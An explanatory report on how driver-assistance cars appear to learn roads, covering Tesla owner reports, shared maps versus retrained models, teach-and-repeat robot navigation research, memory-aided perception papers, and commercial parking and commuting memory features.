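# Cars that learn a road from driver corrections, and the risks of learned driving behaviour

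## What does it mean for a car to learn a road?

Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches while the driver supervises. Such a car may take a junction differently on its tenth visit than on its first, either because it stored information from earlier visits or because its maker sent it an update. People call both of these "learning the road". They work and fail in different ways, but it is hard for the driver to tell which one has happened.

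### The owner reports of 2015

In October 2015, Tesla sent its Model S sedans a wireless software update, version 7.0, that switched on Autopilot. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) reported that properly equipped cars could now steer, change lanes and manage their speed, and that some owners promptly took their hands off the wheel to see how far the system would go. Snyder (2015) reported in Fortune that within a week, other owners complained that Autopilot had steered them off the highway.

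One of the owners with this problem posted about it on the forum Tesla Motors Club. He had driven a little over 300 miles on Autopilot, mostly on a 20-mile commute. On the first day, the car would "dive for the exit ramp" when he was in the right-hand lane, and he kept it on the interstate by applying torque to the wheel until he had passed the ramp. The pull weakened day by day. Eventually the car only wiggled about six inches towards the ramp before recovering, and on the morning he wrote the post, it hesitated so slightly that he did not correct it. Quartz's *Tesla’s self-driving car is already getting smarter* quoted the post at length.

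Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, collected several owners' accounts of cars that seemed to learn a road. On a sharply curved ramp off Interstate 80 in Davis, California, an owner's car first took the bend at full speed, failed to stay in its lane and alerted him to take control immediately. After a few more passes, with firm pressure on the wheel, it slowed down and got round. An owner with the username Khatsalano counted how often he had to take control after an alert on his 23.5-mile commute. He recorded six of these "rescues" on the first day and one on the fourth.

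In the oddest of these cases, the owner, called Sillydriver, had not corrected anything. He was driving Route 50 in Virginia with Autopilot off and watching the system's projected path on the display. The system lost track of the road where it narrows from four lanes to two, and further on, beside a right-turn lane, the projected path bent right and snapped back. Some days later, the projected path was correct in both places, at the same time of day, in the same light and weather, and with no car ahead to follow. He then drove the stretch on Autopilot without trouble.

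At the launch, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described each driver as an "expert trainer for how the autopilot should work" and said of the fleet, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). According to Electrek, he also said that the system should improve every day, though owners might notice the improvement only every week or so.

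### What could have changed

Such reports have at least five possible explanations. The car itself may have stored something, such as a note that the driver keeps steering left at this spot. A map that all the cars share may have changed, so that every Tesla received a better description of that stretch. Tesla may have sent out a retrained or rewritten version of the software that handles exit ramps better in general. Perhaps the software stayed the same but the conditions changed, because the sun was lower, the speed was different, or there was a car ahead to follow. Or the driver may have adapted, by holding the wheel earlier and more firmly or by switching Autopilot off before the places where it failed.

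A commuter who drives the same car on the same road every morning cannot separate these. Comparisons could, if someone set them up.

| If this is the cause | Same car, repeated runs, offline, software unchanged | A second car that nobody has corrected there | A similar road, new to the first car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stored something | Improves after corrections | No improvement | No improvement |
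| A shared map changed | No improvement until new map data arrive | Improves once it has the same data | Improves only if the new data cover that road |
| A retrained model arrived | No further improvement | Improves with the same version | Should improve |
| Conditions varied | Changes with light, speed and traffic, whatever the driver does | Behaves like the first car in the same conditions | Changes with the conditions there |
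| The driver adapted | Seems to improve, until someone else drives | No improvement with a new driver | Seems to improve if the habit carries over |

The runs have to be offline because a maker can send new map data without changing the version number that the owner sees. None of the owners Electrek quoted described such a comparison. Khatsalano's count comes closest to a measurement, but it is one person's tally over four days, with no record of where he had Autopilot on or how firmly he held the wheel.

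A reader of Electrek's article came closer to the second-car test by accident. He had driven his Model S for a week in the Netherlands and Germany and noticed improvement every day. But on a road that he had not driven before and other Teslas used often, his car made the same jerky movements at exits as it had when the software was new. He concluded that his car was not learning from the others. This is only weak evidence against a shared map, because Tesla had released Autopilot in Europe about a week before and the other cars had had little time to supply corrections.

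New software could also explain the change, and this possibility deserves more weight than the enthusiasts gave it. Andyw2100, another forum member, found that with only the cruise control engaged, build 2.7.56 slowed for some curves where earlier builds had held the set speed. If the car in Davis received such a build between one pass and another, the driver's pressure on the wheel had nothing to do with the change. Another of Electrek's readers, himself a Tesla owner, suspected confirmation bias and compared the reports to drivers' claims that higher-octane petrol gives them better mileage. He thought a car improved only when Tesla sent an update.

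The evidence for the shared map is mostly Musk's later account. In September 2016 he told reporters that Tesla was building a list of exceptions for particular places, covering which road markings to heed, where markings disappear, and which radar echoes to ignore. According to Electrek's *Transcript*, he added that this generalised an existing, simpler list of places. Such a list could plausibly have stopped a car from following the road markings into an exit ramp. It would also explain Route 50, where a car could have reported the mismatch between its projected path and the driver's actual one without anyone touching Autopilot. Sillydriver had proposed nearly this scheme in a forum thread called *Skeptical of crowd sourcing claims*, with a person at Tesla reviewing the map and marking where cars should drive straight on. The list fits the curve in Davis less well, because Tesla's release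 notes for the 2016 software, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), list curve speeds that "now" use curvature learned from the fleet, which suggests that the 2015 software did not.

### Owners who saw nothing

Many owners never saw the effect. In *FIRMWARE UPDATE! AP2 Local road driving...and holy crap*, another thread on the same forum, the owner of a car with first-generation Autopilot wrote that it drove off the road at the same spots every day. A second owner replied that his car "remembers a lot". In a December 2018 comment on TeslaTap's *Fleet Learning Suggestion* (2017), a driver complained that Autopilot disengaged every time just past the same rise on his way into town. His car slowed for one bend but not for the next, tighter one.

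The disagreement is sharpest in *Is my Model 3 Autopilot learning?*, a forum thread about a later Tesla. The owner who started it had corrected his week-old car twice when it veered into a left-turn lane at a country crossroads. On the third and fourth passes it kept straight, without having received an update. Another owner said his car steered toward the turn lane at a similar spot on Highway 1 in California all five or six times he passed it.

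Several members replied that the car could not be learning at all. They argued that the neural network is stored on the car's disk and that its version, shown in a debug menu, does not change as one drives. A member who had examined the code had found no learning in it. This is a good argument against the car retraining its network on the road, but a weaker one against it keeping a small, separate list of places, which could grow without changing the network. For the country crossroads, differences in light, speed and the cars ahead seem the most likely explanation, as the members suggested.

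These reports of successes and failures are all anecdotal. People who notice a change are more likely to post about it, and in 2015 Musk had just told them they would notice one. The reports show that some drivers saw their cars behave differently at the same place within days, but they cannot show why.

### One car, a shared map, a shared model

Leave out the weather and the driver, and there are three places where the learning can be.

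A single car can learn a road by storing data that only it uses. This may be a route memory, meaning data about one route such as landmarks, a path or a speed profile, or a simpler note about one spot. The learning would still belong to that car if Tesla's servers kept a copy that no other car used.

A shared map ties each lesson to a particular place. Every car that passes there can use the lesson, even if its driver has never corrected anything, but it does not help at the next junction.

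A shared model does not tie what it learns to a particular place. The maker retrains the software on recordings from many drivers and sends the result to all of them over the air. A car may then do better at exit ramps that no Tesla has ever passed, but it may also do worse at one it used to handle, because the same retraining changed its behaviour there too.

Musk conflated these in his sentence about all the cars learning, and so did informed outsiders. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on driverless cars, said that drivers would teach "not only their own vehicle but also all of the other Tesla vehicles", in remarks reprinted in Stanford CIS's *Musk Says Tesla’s New Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver*. Fehrenbacher more carefully described two processes. Tesla was building high-precision maps from its customers' driving, and it was separately using their data to train algorithms,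 which it then tested and put into upcoming software. The second process can hardly explain a car that improves between Tuesday and Wednesday. One member of the sceptics' thread, who had developed algorithms himself, recalled that getting from new data to an updated product often took months.

A member of the Model 3 thread argued against learning in one car, because the maker would have no control over anything wrong the car learned and ought to give anything right to everyone. That argument works for keeping out of a turn lane, but not for preferences, where the right answer differs from owner to owner. Tesla has since introduced this kind of learning for preferences. Version 15 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which began reaching customers in November 2026, can slow down for speed cameras. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location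 and no longer slows there. The release notes, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) printed in full, also mention parking choices based on the owner's own history, as well as navigation that comes from a shared model trained on the whole fleet's route preferences.

Carmakers do not always say which kind of learning they mean. In July 2026 Musk promised that cars would gradually remember each owner's actions and adjust to them. *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* (赵, 2026) noted that Tesla had not said whether this learning would happen in the car or in the cloud.

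### What a driver corrects

Driving software has three jobs. Sensing uses cameras, radar and other instruments to locate the lanes and other vehicles. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control turns the plan into movements of the steering, brakes and motor. The *driving policy* is the part of the software that turns what the car senses into a planned path or a control command. When a car swerves toward an exit, the driver feels the same tug on the wheel whether the car has mistaken the ramp's edge line for the edge of its own lane, which is a sensing fault, or has read the lines correctly and chosen a bad path.

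For years Tesla's engineers wrote much of the driving policy by hand, as explicit rules. According to Fortune (2025), the company didn't finish switching to a neural network that covers the whole task until the end of September 2024. Engineers call such a network an end-to-end model, meaning one trained network, or a jointly trained set of them, that turns sensor data into a planned path. The change matters for learning because an engineer can amend a written rule for turn lanes without changing the other rules, while a trained network may have no separate rule to amend.

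A *takeover* happens when the driver steers, brakes, accelerates or changes the set speed while the car's software is driving. Engineers and owners also call it an intervention or correction. Some takeovers end the automated driving, as when the Model 3 owner turned the wheel and heard Autopilot cancel, while others only override it for a moment. A takeover shows when and where a person disagreed with the car's driving, but not why. To find out, Tesla's version 14 put up a menu after each takeover with the choices Parking, Navigation, Critical and Other. The menu stayed up until the driver answered, and many annoyed owners pressed "Critical" every time, as Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported. Tesla removed the menu in version 15. Musk wrote in June 2026 that parking at the destination was by far the most common reason for intervening, in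 a post that LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026) reproduced. If he is right, most takeovers now reflect a preference about where to stop, and relatively few mark a dangerous mistake.

How much correcting a driver must do depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must monitor the road continuously and be ready to take control immediately. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018) gives Autopilot as an example of Level 2. A Level 3 system drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need the driver to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 system has no limiting conditions. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in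 US* (2026) reports that Tesla's version 15 still requires the driver to watch the road at all times. This kind of supervision produces the corrections, so most of the learning discussed here takes place at Level 2.

### Intended behaviour

To say that a car has learned the wrong thing, one needs some idea of its *intended behaviour*. This could come from what the maker specified, what the law requires, or what the driver has been told to expect. By all three standards, the car at the exit ramp should have stayed on the interstate.

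Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* tells drivers that the steering function works "within a clearly marked lane", but on Route 50 the dashed line disappears for a while at the spot where Sillydriver's display went astray. A car that wanders there has failed its driver, but it isn't clear that the car has failed to do what Tesla describes.

Drivers' wishes conflict openly with the law when it comes to speed. According to a 2023 recall document published by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, Tesla withdrew an option that let drivers set their speed a fixed amount above the detected limit. It kept the option to exceed the limit by a percentage, and added a warning glow on the display for set speeds more than 50% over the limit. Tesla's specification therefore still accommodated drivers who wanted to break the speed limit.

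The speed-camera memory in version 15 raises the same difficulty. A driver who presses the accelerator twice at one camera may be in a hurry, may know that the camera faces the other carriageway, or may have a lorry close behind. In each case, the car saves the location and does not slow there again until someone deletes the entry from a menu.

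## How can a car record a route and drive it again?

The most literal way for a single car to learn a road is to store the path a person drove and then follow it. Robotics engineers call this teach-and-repeat navigation. *Visual Teach and Repeat for Long-Range Rover Autonomy* (Furgale and Barfoot, 2010) describes a system that did this over several kilometres using only a stereo camera. Furgale and Barfoot designed it for planetary rovers, which have no GPS, and tested it with a six-wheeled rover in Toronto and on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic.

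### Teaching and repeating

On the teaching drive, a person drives the rover while the camera takes a pair of images about every 20 cm. Software picks out small distinctive patches in each pair, such as a dark spot on a rock. It uses the difference between a patch's positions in the left and right images to work out how far away the patch is. It stores each patch as a landmark, with a 3D position and 64 numbers that describe its appearance. The software also tracks the landmarks from one image to the next to estimate how the rover has moved, a technique called visual odometry. It stores the rover's path as a series of positions half a metre apart.

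The software then cuts the route into small maps, each covering 5 m of path and overlapping the next by half. It never joins them into one accurate map. Errors in visual odometry add up, so when Furgale and Barfoot plotted their reconstruction of a 5 km route against GPS, the two tracks were far apart. The errors did no harm because the rover only has to locate itself relative to the few metres of path around it. The stored route took up 348 MB per kilometre.

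On the repeat drive, the rover loads the small map for its location and looks for the stored landmarks in its current images. If enough of them match, the software calculates how far the rover is from the path and how far its heading is off, and a controller steers to reduce both errors. Halfway along each small map, the rover loads the next one. Each map also sets a speed, from 1 metre per second on smooth, straight stretches down to 0.35 on rough or twisting ones.

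The rover's computer could only match landmarks in every third image, so the rover used visual odometry to track its position in between. An earlier version without visual odometry failed too easily on grass and rough ground when the light changed. With visual odometry, the rover could cross a stretch where no landmarks matched and start matching again on the far side.

### Correcting an error

To see how the steering correction works, suppose the taught path runs straight along a lane. At one point on the teaching drive, a gantry sign 10 m away and a church tower 200 m away were both dead ahead. On the repeat drive, the car reaches this point 0.4 m to the left of the path and pointing 3° too far left.

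The heading error shifts both landmarks 3° to the right in the image. The sideways error shifts the sign by another 2.3°, the angle whose tangent is 0.4/10, but the tower by only 0.1°. The sign therefore appears 5.3° to the right of its stored position, and the tower 3.1°. The software can use the tower's shift as a close estimate of the heading error, and calculate the sideways error from the difference between the two shifts.

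With a common steering rule, the software picks a point on the stored path some distance ahead and steers the car towards it along a circular arc. If the point is L metres away at an angle α from the direction the car is facing, the arc has a curvature of 2 sin α / L. For a point 10 m away and 5.3° to the right, the curvature is about 0.018 per metre, which gives a circle with a radius of 54 m. A car with 2.8 m between its axles would turn its front wheels about 3° to the right to follow it. The software recalculates the arc many times a second, and the angle α shrinks as the car gets closer to the path.

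The heading matters as much as the position. If the same car were still 0.4 m too far left but pointing 3° to the right, the rule would turn the wheels slightly left to keep the car from overshooting the path.

Some simpler systems do not separate the two errors. In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026), the robot stores an image at regular distances and measures only how far the current view has shifted sideways. Clement, Kelly and Barfoot (2017) noted in *Monocular Visual Teach and Repeat Aided by Local Ground Planarity* that the sideways error is harder to estimate with a single camera, which cannot measure distances directly. Furgale and Barfoot's rover had two lenses, but most of the landmarks it used were near the horizon and helped more with heading than with position. Still, in a 450 m test, the rover's estimate of its sideways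 error stayed within 0.2 m of the GPS measurement whenever it could match landmarks.

### How well it worked

Furgale and Barfoot taught the rover 27 routes, between 47 m and nearly 5 km long, and made 60 attempts to repeat them. The rover covered 32.919 km, and a person drove 128 m of that, which gives an autonomy rate of 99.6%.

The rate measures distance, so it doesn't show how often an attempt ended early. The longest autonomous drive, 3.2 km, was an unfinished attempt at the 5 km route. The rover stopped about two thirds of the way along, and a second attempt from the other end stopped a third of the way along. Both count as fully autonomous because nobody steered on the part that the rover completed. Of the 60 attempts listed, 53 (88%) reached the end without help, which is the more useful figure for someone who wants to be driven to work. Whenever the rover needed help, it stopped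 on the path and signalled the operator.

A later version of the system drove more than 140 km in eleven days on a 5 km network of paths in a gravel pit, through changes in light, weather and terrain, and again covered 99.6% of the distance by itself. Other researchers have simplified the method. In *Fast and Robust Bio-inspired Teach and Repeat Navigation* (2020), the robot mostly counts wheel rotations and uses one low-resolution camera to correct its heading and its progress along the path. The paper reports that a robot could even repeat a route taught with a very different kind of robot.

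### Why a stored path is not enough in traffic

Furgale and Barfoot's rover had no obstacle detection and hardly needed it on Devon Island, but a car that replayed a route without it would hit any vehicle stopped in its lane. Obstacle avoidance for robots that follow a set path has since become its own research subject, with papers such as *Along Similar Lines* (2022) and *Off the Beaten Track* (2023).

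A taught path also preserves whatever happened on the teaching drive. Some of the rover's routes came from a path-planning program, which sometimes drove it into a dead end and backed it out along its own track. When the rover repeated such a route, its controller steered it into a wide U-turn there and left it facing the wrong way. Furgale and Barfoot had to add a step that found and removed these detours. Similarly, if a commuter swings around a parked van or crawls past a junction behind a slow lorry while teaching a route, the recording will contain the swerve or the low speed but not the reason for it.

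A recorded route can reasonably supply the layout of the road, a usual line through it, and a speed to treat as an upper limit. The car must sense everything that can differ between two drives, including other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the colour of the traffic lights, temporary signs, and ice or standing water. It must also work out who has priority each time. Commercial systems that learn a commute or a parking manoeuvre therefore have to combine the recorded route with live sensing.

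### Memory that helps the car perceive

A memory that contains no path can help the car interpret what its sensors currently detect. The planning software then chooses the path as usual.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving*, built a memory like this for road markings. It divides a city into tiles, which start empty. When a car drives through, a neural network turns its camera images into a grid of numbers, called features, that describes the road from above. The software combines these with the features that earlier cars stored for the same spot, and saves the updated features back to the tile. A decoder turns them into a map of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. Driving changes only the tiles, not the network. All cars share the tiles, so this is a shared map in the sense of the previous section.

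A learned gate decides how far each update changes the memory. The rule is

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate,

where the candidate mixes the live features with part of the old memory, and z lies between 0 and 1. If z were always 0.2, only about 11% of the original would remain after ten updates, apart from what the candidates carried over. A high z lets one bad view spoil the memory, and a low z makes it slow to register that the road has changed. The network therefore sets z separately for each spot. Xiong and colleagues found that it gave the live view more weight where that view was good, and relied more on the memory at junctions and far from the car.

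They tested this on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving recordings. They scored each predicted map by the area it shared with the true map, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. For their main model, the memory raised the average score from 43.01 to 48.54. The gain was 5.20 points in normal conditions, 5.92 in rain and 7.73 at night. The model scored higher at night with the memory (48.12) than in normal conditions without it (43.62).

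Remembering earlier trips accounts for only part of this gain. A simpler version of the system gained 2.30 points when Xiong and colleagues let it store features from the current drive only, and 3.81 when they included earlier trips. The scores also depend heavily on where the network was trained. In a second test, on Boston roads that did not overlap with the training roads, the memory added more, 6.89 points, but the score still reached only 29.13. That test also had far less training data, so the unfamiliar roads may explain only part of the lower score.

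### The Cornell experiments

A group at Cornell University used data from past drives to help detect other road users. Their cars carried lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. A child 60 m away may produce only a few dozen points, too few to distinguish the child from a small tree. If the lidar detected nothing standing at that spot on earlier drives, the object is probably not a tree.

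The system HINDSIGHT, which You, Luo and colleagues (2022) presented in *Hindsight is 20/20*, uses this. It combines the scans from up to five past drives into a grid of 0.3 m cells and computes a set of features for each cell. During a new drive, it adds to every lidar point the features stored for that location, and an ordinary detection program takes the points and their features as input. Looking up the features takes 3.4 milliseconds.

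The table shows how one of the four tested detection programs performed on recordings made by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The scores are average precision out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Memory used | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 22.1 | 44.8 |
| One past drive | 66.8 | 31.4 | 46.3 |
| Up to two | 70.0 | 42.7 | 52.9 |
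| Up to five | 70.7 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| Up to five, position off by about 0.3 m | 70.1 | 37.9 | 49.4 |
| Up to five, position off by about 1 m | 60.9 | 16.7 | 30.1 |

Two past drives give nearly all the benefit, so a commuter's car could in principle have a useful memory after two days of driving to work. But the last row shows that when the car's position estimate is off by about a metre, it attaches the wrong memories to what it senses and detects all three kinds of road user worse than it would with no memory. The gains were also much smaller on the nuScenes recordings, which have sparser lidar data. The pedestrian score there rose from 10.7 to 17.3.

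The group's second system, MODEST, uses repeated drives to train a detector without human labels. *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that things that move are rarely in the same place a few days later. For each point in a scan, the software counts the lidar points close to it on each of T drives. It converts the counts into shares of the total, calculates the entropy of those shares (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and divides by log T to get a score. Over four drives, a wall that returns 10 points each time scores 1, and a car that returns 40 points on one drive and none on the others scores 0.

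The software groups low-scoring points into objects, discards any that float in the air or are as big as buildings, and trains a detector on the rest. The first labels miss cars that stayed parked throughout, but the detector finds many of them because they have the same shape as cars that moved. MODEST then repeatedly trains new detectors on the output of the old ones. On the Lyft recordings, the final detector scored 64.4, against 69.5 for one trained on human labels. On nuScenes it scored only 11.8, against 22.2. The trained detector also works on roads with no earlier recorded drives, so repeated drives on particular roads helped train a model that can be used elsewhere.

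The results above come from the Lyft and nuScenes recordings. Inverse reported that the group tested its idea by driving 40 times around the same 18 km loop in the Ithaca, New York, area, where Cornell is, but those drives belong to a companion dataset. *Ithaca365* (Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which describes that dataset, gives the loop's length as 15 km and the period as a year and a half. *Memorize What Matters* (2024), which later used the data, dates the drives to between August 2021 and March 2022.

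The mix-up matters because the Ithaca drives include snow and night driving, while the recordings used to test HINDSIGHT have no snow. The HINDSIGHT paper names a snowstorm or an accident as cases where the memory might mislead the detector, and says that no data were available to test this.

### When the road looks different

Changes in light alone can make a recorded route unusable. Furgale and Barfoot left a camera standing beside a short taught route and tried to match landmarks every 30 seconds. After ten hours, too few matched. They ran this test only once, but the rover's drives gave similar results. On one route across fist-sized rocks, the rover set off four hours after the teaching drive, could match landmarks only 10% of the time, and stopped before the end. It completed the same route the next morning. The software had picked out differences in ground colour on overcast days,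 but in sunshine it picked out the edges of shadows, which move during the day.

Snow and darkness also make software that recognises the road without a stored map less accurate. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues trained a network on sunny drives around the Ithaca loop and had it mark the road surface, including the parts hidden under snow or behind cars. Beyond 30 m, the overlap between the marked area and the true road was 57.3% in sunshine, 47.0% in snow and 46.7% at night. Networks trained on snowy or night drives reached about 55% when tested in the conditions they were trained on.

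One approach is to keep several recordings of the same route. Furgale and Barfoot proposed teaching a route in different kinds of light, then using whichever recording best matches the current conditions. Another approach is to update the stored landmarks on each repeat drive. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* compares strategies for doing this.

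### When the road itself has changed

In bad light the landmarks stop matching, so the system can at least detect a problem. Roadworks and repainted lanes are more dangerous because the landmarks may still match. If a crew shifts a lane two metres to the left and puts barriers across the old one, the buildings, trees and horizon stay where they were. A car that locates itself by these will calculate its position correctly and steer accurately along the recorded path, which now leads into the barriers.

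None of the papers discussed here reports a test of this case. Xiong and colleagues designed their gate partly with changing roads in mind, but their experiments measured only how well it handles poor views. The gate tends to rely on the memory where the live view is weak, which is sensible as long as the road stays the same. At a repainted junction on a wet night, it would rely on the old markings where the cameras can't see the new ones clearly.

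To catch such a change, the software has to compare the layout of the road as well as the landmarks. It can check whether the stored path crosses a lane line or barrier that the sensors detect now, and whether the car ahead is following a different line. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues used a similar comparison when they transferred road outlines from clear days to snowy ones, discarding any location where the outline overlapped less than 80% with the others for the same place. MODEST's counts could also help, since a kerb that was there on every past drive but is missing today may mean the road has changed. All these checks need a clear live view. If the cameras cannot detect any lane lines, finding no conflict is not evidence that the memory is still right.

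The rover's response to a failed match is unsuitable for a car. The rover drove on for up to 50 m by visual odometry, then stopped and called for help. That is cautious at walking pace, but a car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in less than two seconds. The rover was also up to half a metre off its path after one such stretch, and a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m of space on each side. Stopping in a live lane is also hazardous.

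A car should therefore stop using its memory of the route as soon as it conflicts with a clear live view, and drive as it would on a road it has never driven. If the live view is poor as well, the car should slow down and alert the driver to take over while there is still time.

The software should rewrite the stored route only after several drives show the same change, because a single conflict with the route may only mean that a lorry was unloading in the lane. It should also keep the old version, since most roadworks are temporary. With a shared map, other cars may have reported the change before this one arrives, whereas a car that relies only on its own memory always starts its first drive after the change with the old route.

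## Which cars on sale have learned their owners' routes?

Carmakers have sold route memory mostly for parking. At walking pace, a car can stop and leave the rest to a person, as the Canadian rover did when its landmarks stopped matching. In 2023, several Chinese makers announced that their cars would learn the owner's whole commute. Later Tesla software remembers where each owner likes to park.

### Parking from memory

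In 2021 XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, added a function called Valet Parking Assist to high-end versions of its P7 saloon through a software update. The owner first drove from the entrance of a car park to a space, and the car could then repeat the trip. *Tesla rival Xpeng gets self-driving parking assist* (Feng) reports that a route could be up to 1 km long and that the function covered up to 100 spaces, but only one in each car park. The driver had to stay in the car while it parked. Hyundai and Weltmeister already sold similar functions.

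Jiang Wei, who leads research on connected vehicles at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Feng that the function needed no internet connection because it used visual recognition and semantic maps. A semantic map records what objects are, such as pillars and lane arrows, as well as where they are. The system also did not use GPS, which rarely works underground. InsideEVs' *We Check Out XPeng's Valet Parking Assist* reports that the journalist Mark Andrews, who tried a beta version, had to watch an instruction video and pass a test before the car would enable it.

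The P7 could only drive to the space it had learned and could not look for a free one, so Jiang thought the feature was of little use in places a driver would park only once. InsideEVs expected it to suit China, where many people live in apartment blocks with a reserved space underground and often have another at work.

Continental, a German parts supplier, explained the method in a 2017 press release, *Driving Lessons for Cars*. The method is a form of teach-and-repeat navigation that uses the car's cameras and radars. Continental promised that the car would steer around a dustbin if it could, and stop for playing children. In the version Continental expected to reach production in 2020, the driver could get out, but the car would move only while the driver held down a button on a key or phone.

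European makers set much tighter limits than XPeng does. The figures below come from BMW's X5 manual (2023), Porsche's *Park Assist (from MY T, 2026)*, and press material from Volkswagen and Audi. Audi describes its larger system and the A3's system separately.

| Car or system | Manoeuvres it can store | Longest manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| XPeng P7 | 100, one per car park | 1 km |
| BMW X5 | 10 | 200 m, with about 600 m in total |
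| Porsche Macan | 5 | 200 m |
| Audi park assist pro | 5 | 200 m |
| Audi A3 | 5 | 50 m |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 | 50 m |

Three full-length manoeuvres would use up the BMW's allowance. To record one, the owner presses a button at the starting point and drives to the space at no more than 15 km/h. The Passat's system keeps the last 50 m driven, so its owner can park first and then decide whether to save the manoeuvre. When either car returns to the right place, it offers to take over.

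BMW lets owners record the same manoeuvre several times in different light, as Furgale and Barfoot suggested for their rover. While the car repeats a manoeuvre, the driver can slow it with the brake, but any other intervention cancels the function. According to another BMW manual (ManualsLib, 2023), the car also cancels a manoeuvre by itself when it meets an obstacle, a slippery or snow-covered surface, a steep slope or a lane that is too narrow. It then stops and selects Park, and the driver can resume the manoeuvre later.

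Trained parking is still on sale. BMW offers it in Britain, and Volkswagen's *Parking assist systems for the new ID.3 Neo at a glance* lists it as an option. The Volkswagen driver must first drive the manoeuvre once manually, then monitor the car each time it repeats it. Audi describes its 200 m version as a function for private property. An owner cannot tell from these limits how often the car completes a manoeuvre without help.

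### The commuting modes of 2023

Navigation assistance drives the car along a planned route, including turns and junctions, while the driver supervises. Chinese makers call it NOA, short for Navigate on Autopilot. In 2023 they were competing to extend it from motorways to city streets, but most still relied on detailed maps and released it one city at a time. XPeng's version covered Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing at the time. A commuting mode would let an owner elsewhere teach the car one route without waiting for the maker to release the feature there.

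TMTPost's *Autonomous Driving Technology Finds a New Lane in China* traces the idea of a car that learns its owner's routes to an XPeng announcement in March 2023. XPeng later presented the feature as AI Valet Driver. According to Credentino's article *Chinese brand's new AI Valet learns your commute*, the owner would drive a route once, anywhere in a city, and the car would memorise it and drive it alone the next time. XPeng also said that the car would learn the owner's driving style and that owners could share their routes.

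Li Auto, another Chinese maker, expected its system to need longer to learn a route. Owners of cars with AD Max, its more capable driver-assistance package, would enter their commute and then drive it as usual while the system trained. Gabriella (2023), in *Li Auto starts media test drive for urban NOA technology*, reported that the company estimated up to a week for a simple route and two to three weeks for a complex one. Li Auto claimed that the function would cover more than 95% of commuting scenarios and compared it to a private lift.

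The longer training makes sense because Li Auto's system used data from several drives through each junction, according to a talk that the company's product director for driver assistance gave to a group of owners in August 2023. He said the method was based on the Neural Map Prior described in the previous section. In 42HOW's *Is Human-like Decision Making the Key to NOA in Cities?*, a machine translation of a Chinese report on the talk, the director describes the commuting mode as a shared product. Owners were therefore helping to build a shared map, although each would have felt they were teaching their own car.

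DJI, better known for drones, announced a "Memory Driving Mode" in June 2023. It was meant to run on low-cost hardware in the Baojun Yunduo, a Chinese electric hatchback.

### Why makers wanted owners to do the mapping

The main reason was cost. According to an industry white paper cited by TMTPost, a survey car can map about 500 km of road a day to decimetre accuracy, at roughly 10 yuan per kilometre. At centimetre accuracy, it maps about 100 km a day, and each kilometre may cost thousands of yuan. Surveying a 20 km commute would cost about 200 yuan at decimetre accuracy and tens of thousands at centimetre accuracy. A car also needs precise positioning equipment to use such a map. The maps were also slow to update, and few companies held the top-level licence to make them.

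Commuters would collect the data at no extra cost, on the roads where they most wanted help. The makers hoped to combine data from enough commutes into a base map of a whole city. Zhong Xuedan, a vice president at Tencent's transport business, thought it was easier to start with commutes than with a whole city, but told TMTPost that this approach "may be a transitional phase".

The article raised doubts about the data. Survey cars often work around midnight or in the early morning, when the roads are quiet. Commuters mostly drive in the rush hour, when other vehicles block the cameras' view of the road. Repeated drives can fill some of the gaps, since a bus that hides a lane marking on Monday may not be there on Tuesday. Repeated drives help less where cars queue in the same turning lane every morning and cover the same arrows.

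Yang Wenli, head of Beijing Lingjun Technology, said city streets are 10 to 100 times harder to drive than motorways, especially in the morning rush hour, when there are more road users and they behave less predictably. A stored route can help a car choose its lane, but the car still has to respond to other road users.

TMTPost also doubted that owners would accept a long training period with no guarantee of a good result. The makers would have to comply with the rules on collecting road data. Jiang had raised a similar concern about XPeng's parking function in 2021, asking who owned the data and how the company would use it. XPeng declined to comment on privacy.

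### What the makers delivered

Li Auto published the most detailed schedule. CnEVPost, a news site that covers Chinese electric cars, reported that the company would start with selected users in ten cities in September 2023, expand to 50 cities in November and 100 in December, and reach all users by the second quarter of 2024. Li Auto also planned to test route sharing in four cities before the end of 2023.

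In late September, TMTPost reported that the internal test had begun, which is evidence of a working trial but not of a finished product. TMTPost and CnEVPost disagree about the January 2024 release. TMTPost said it would bring the commuting mode to all AD Max cars, while CnEVPost said it would be a rebuilt version of the motorway function. Reports from 2023 cannot show whether Li Auto, XPeng or DJI kept their promises, or whether any commuting mode is still on sale in 2026.

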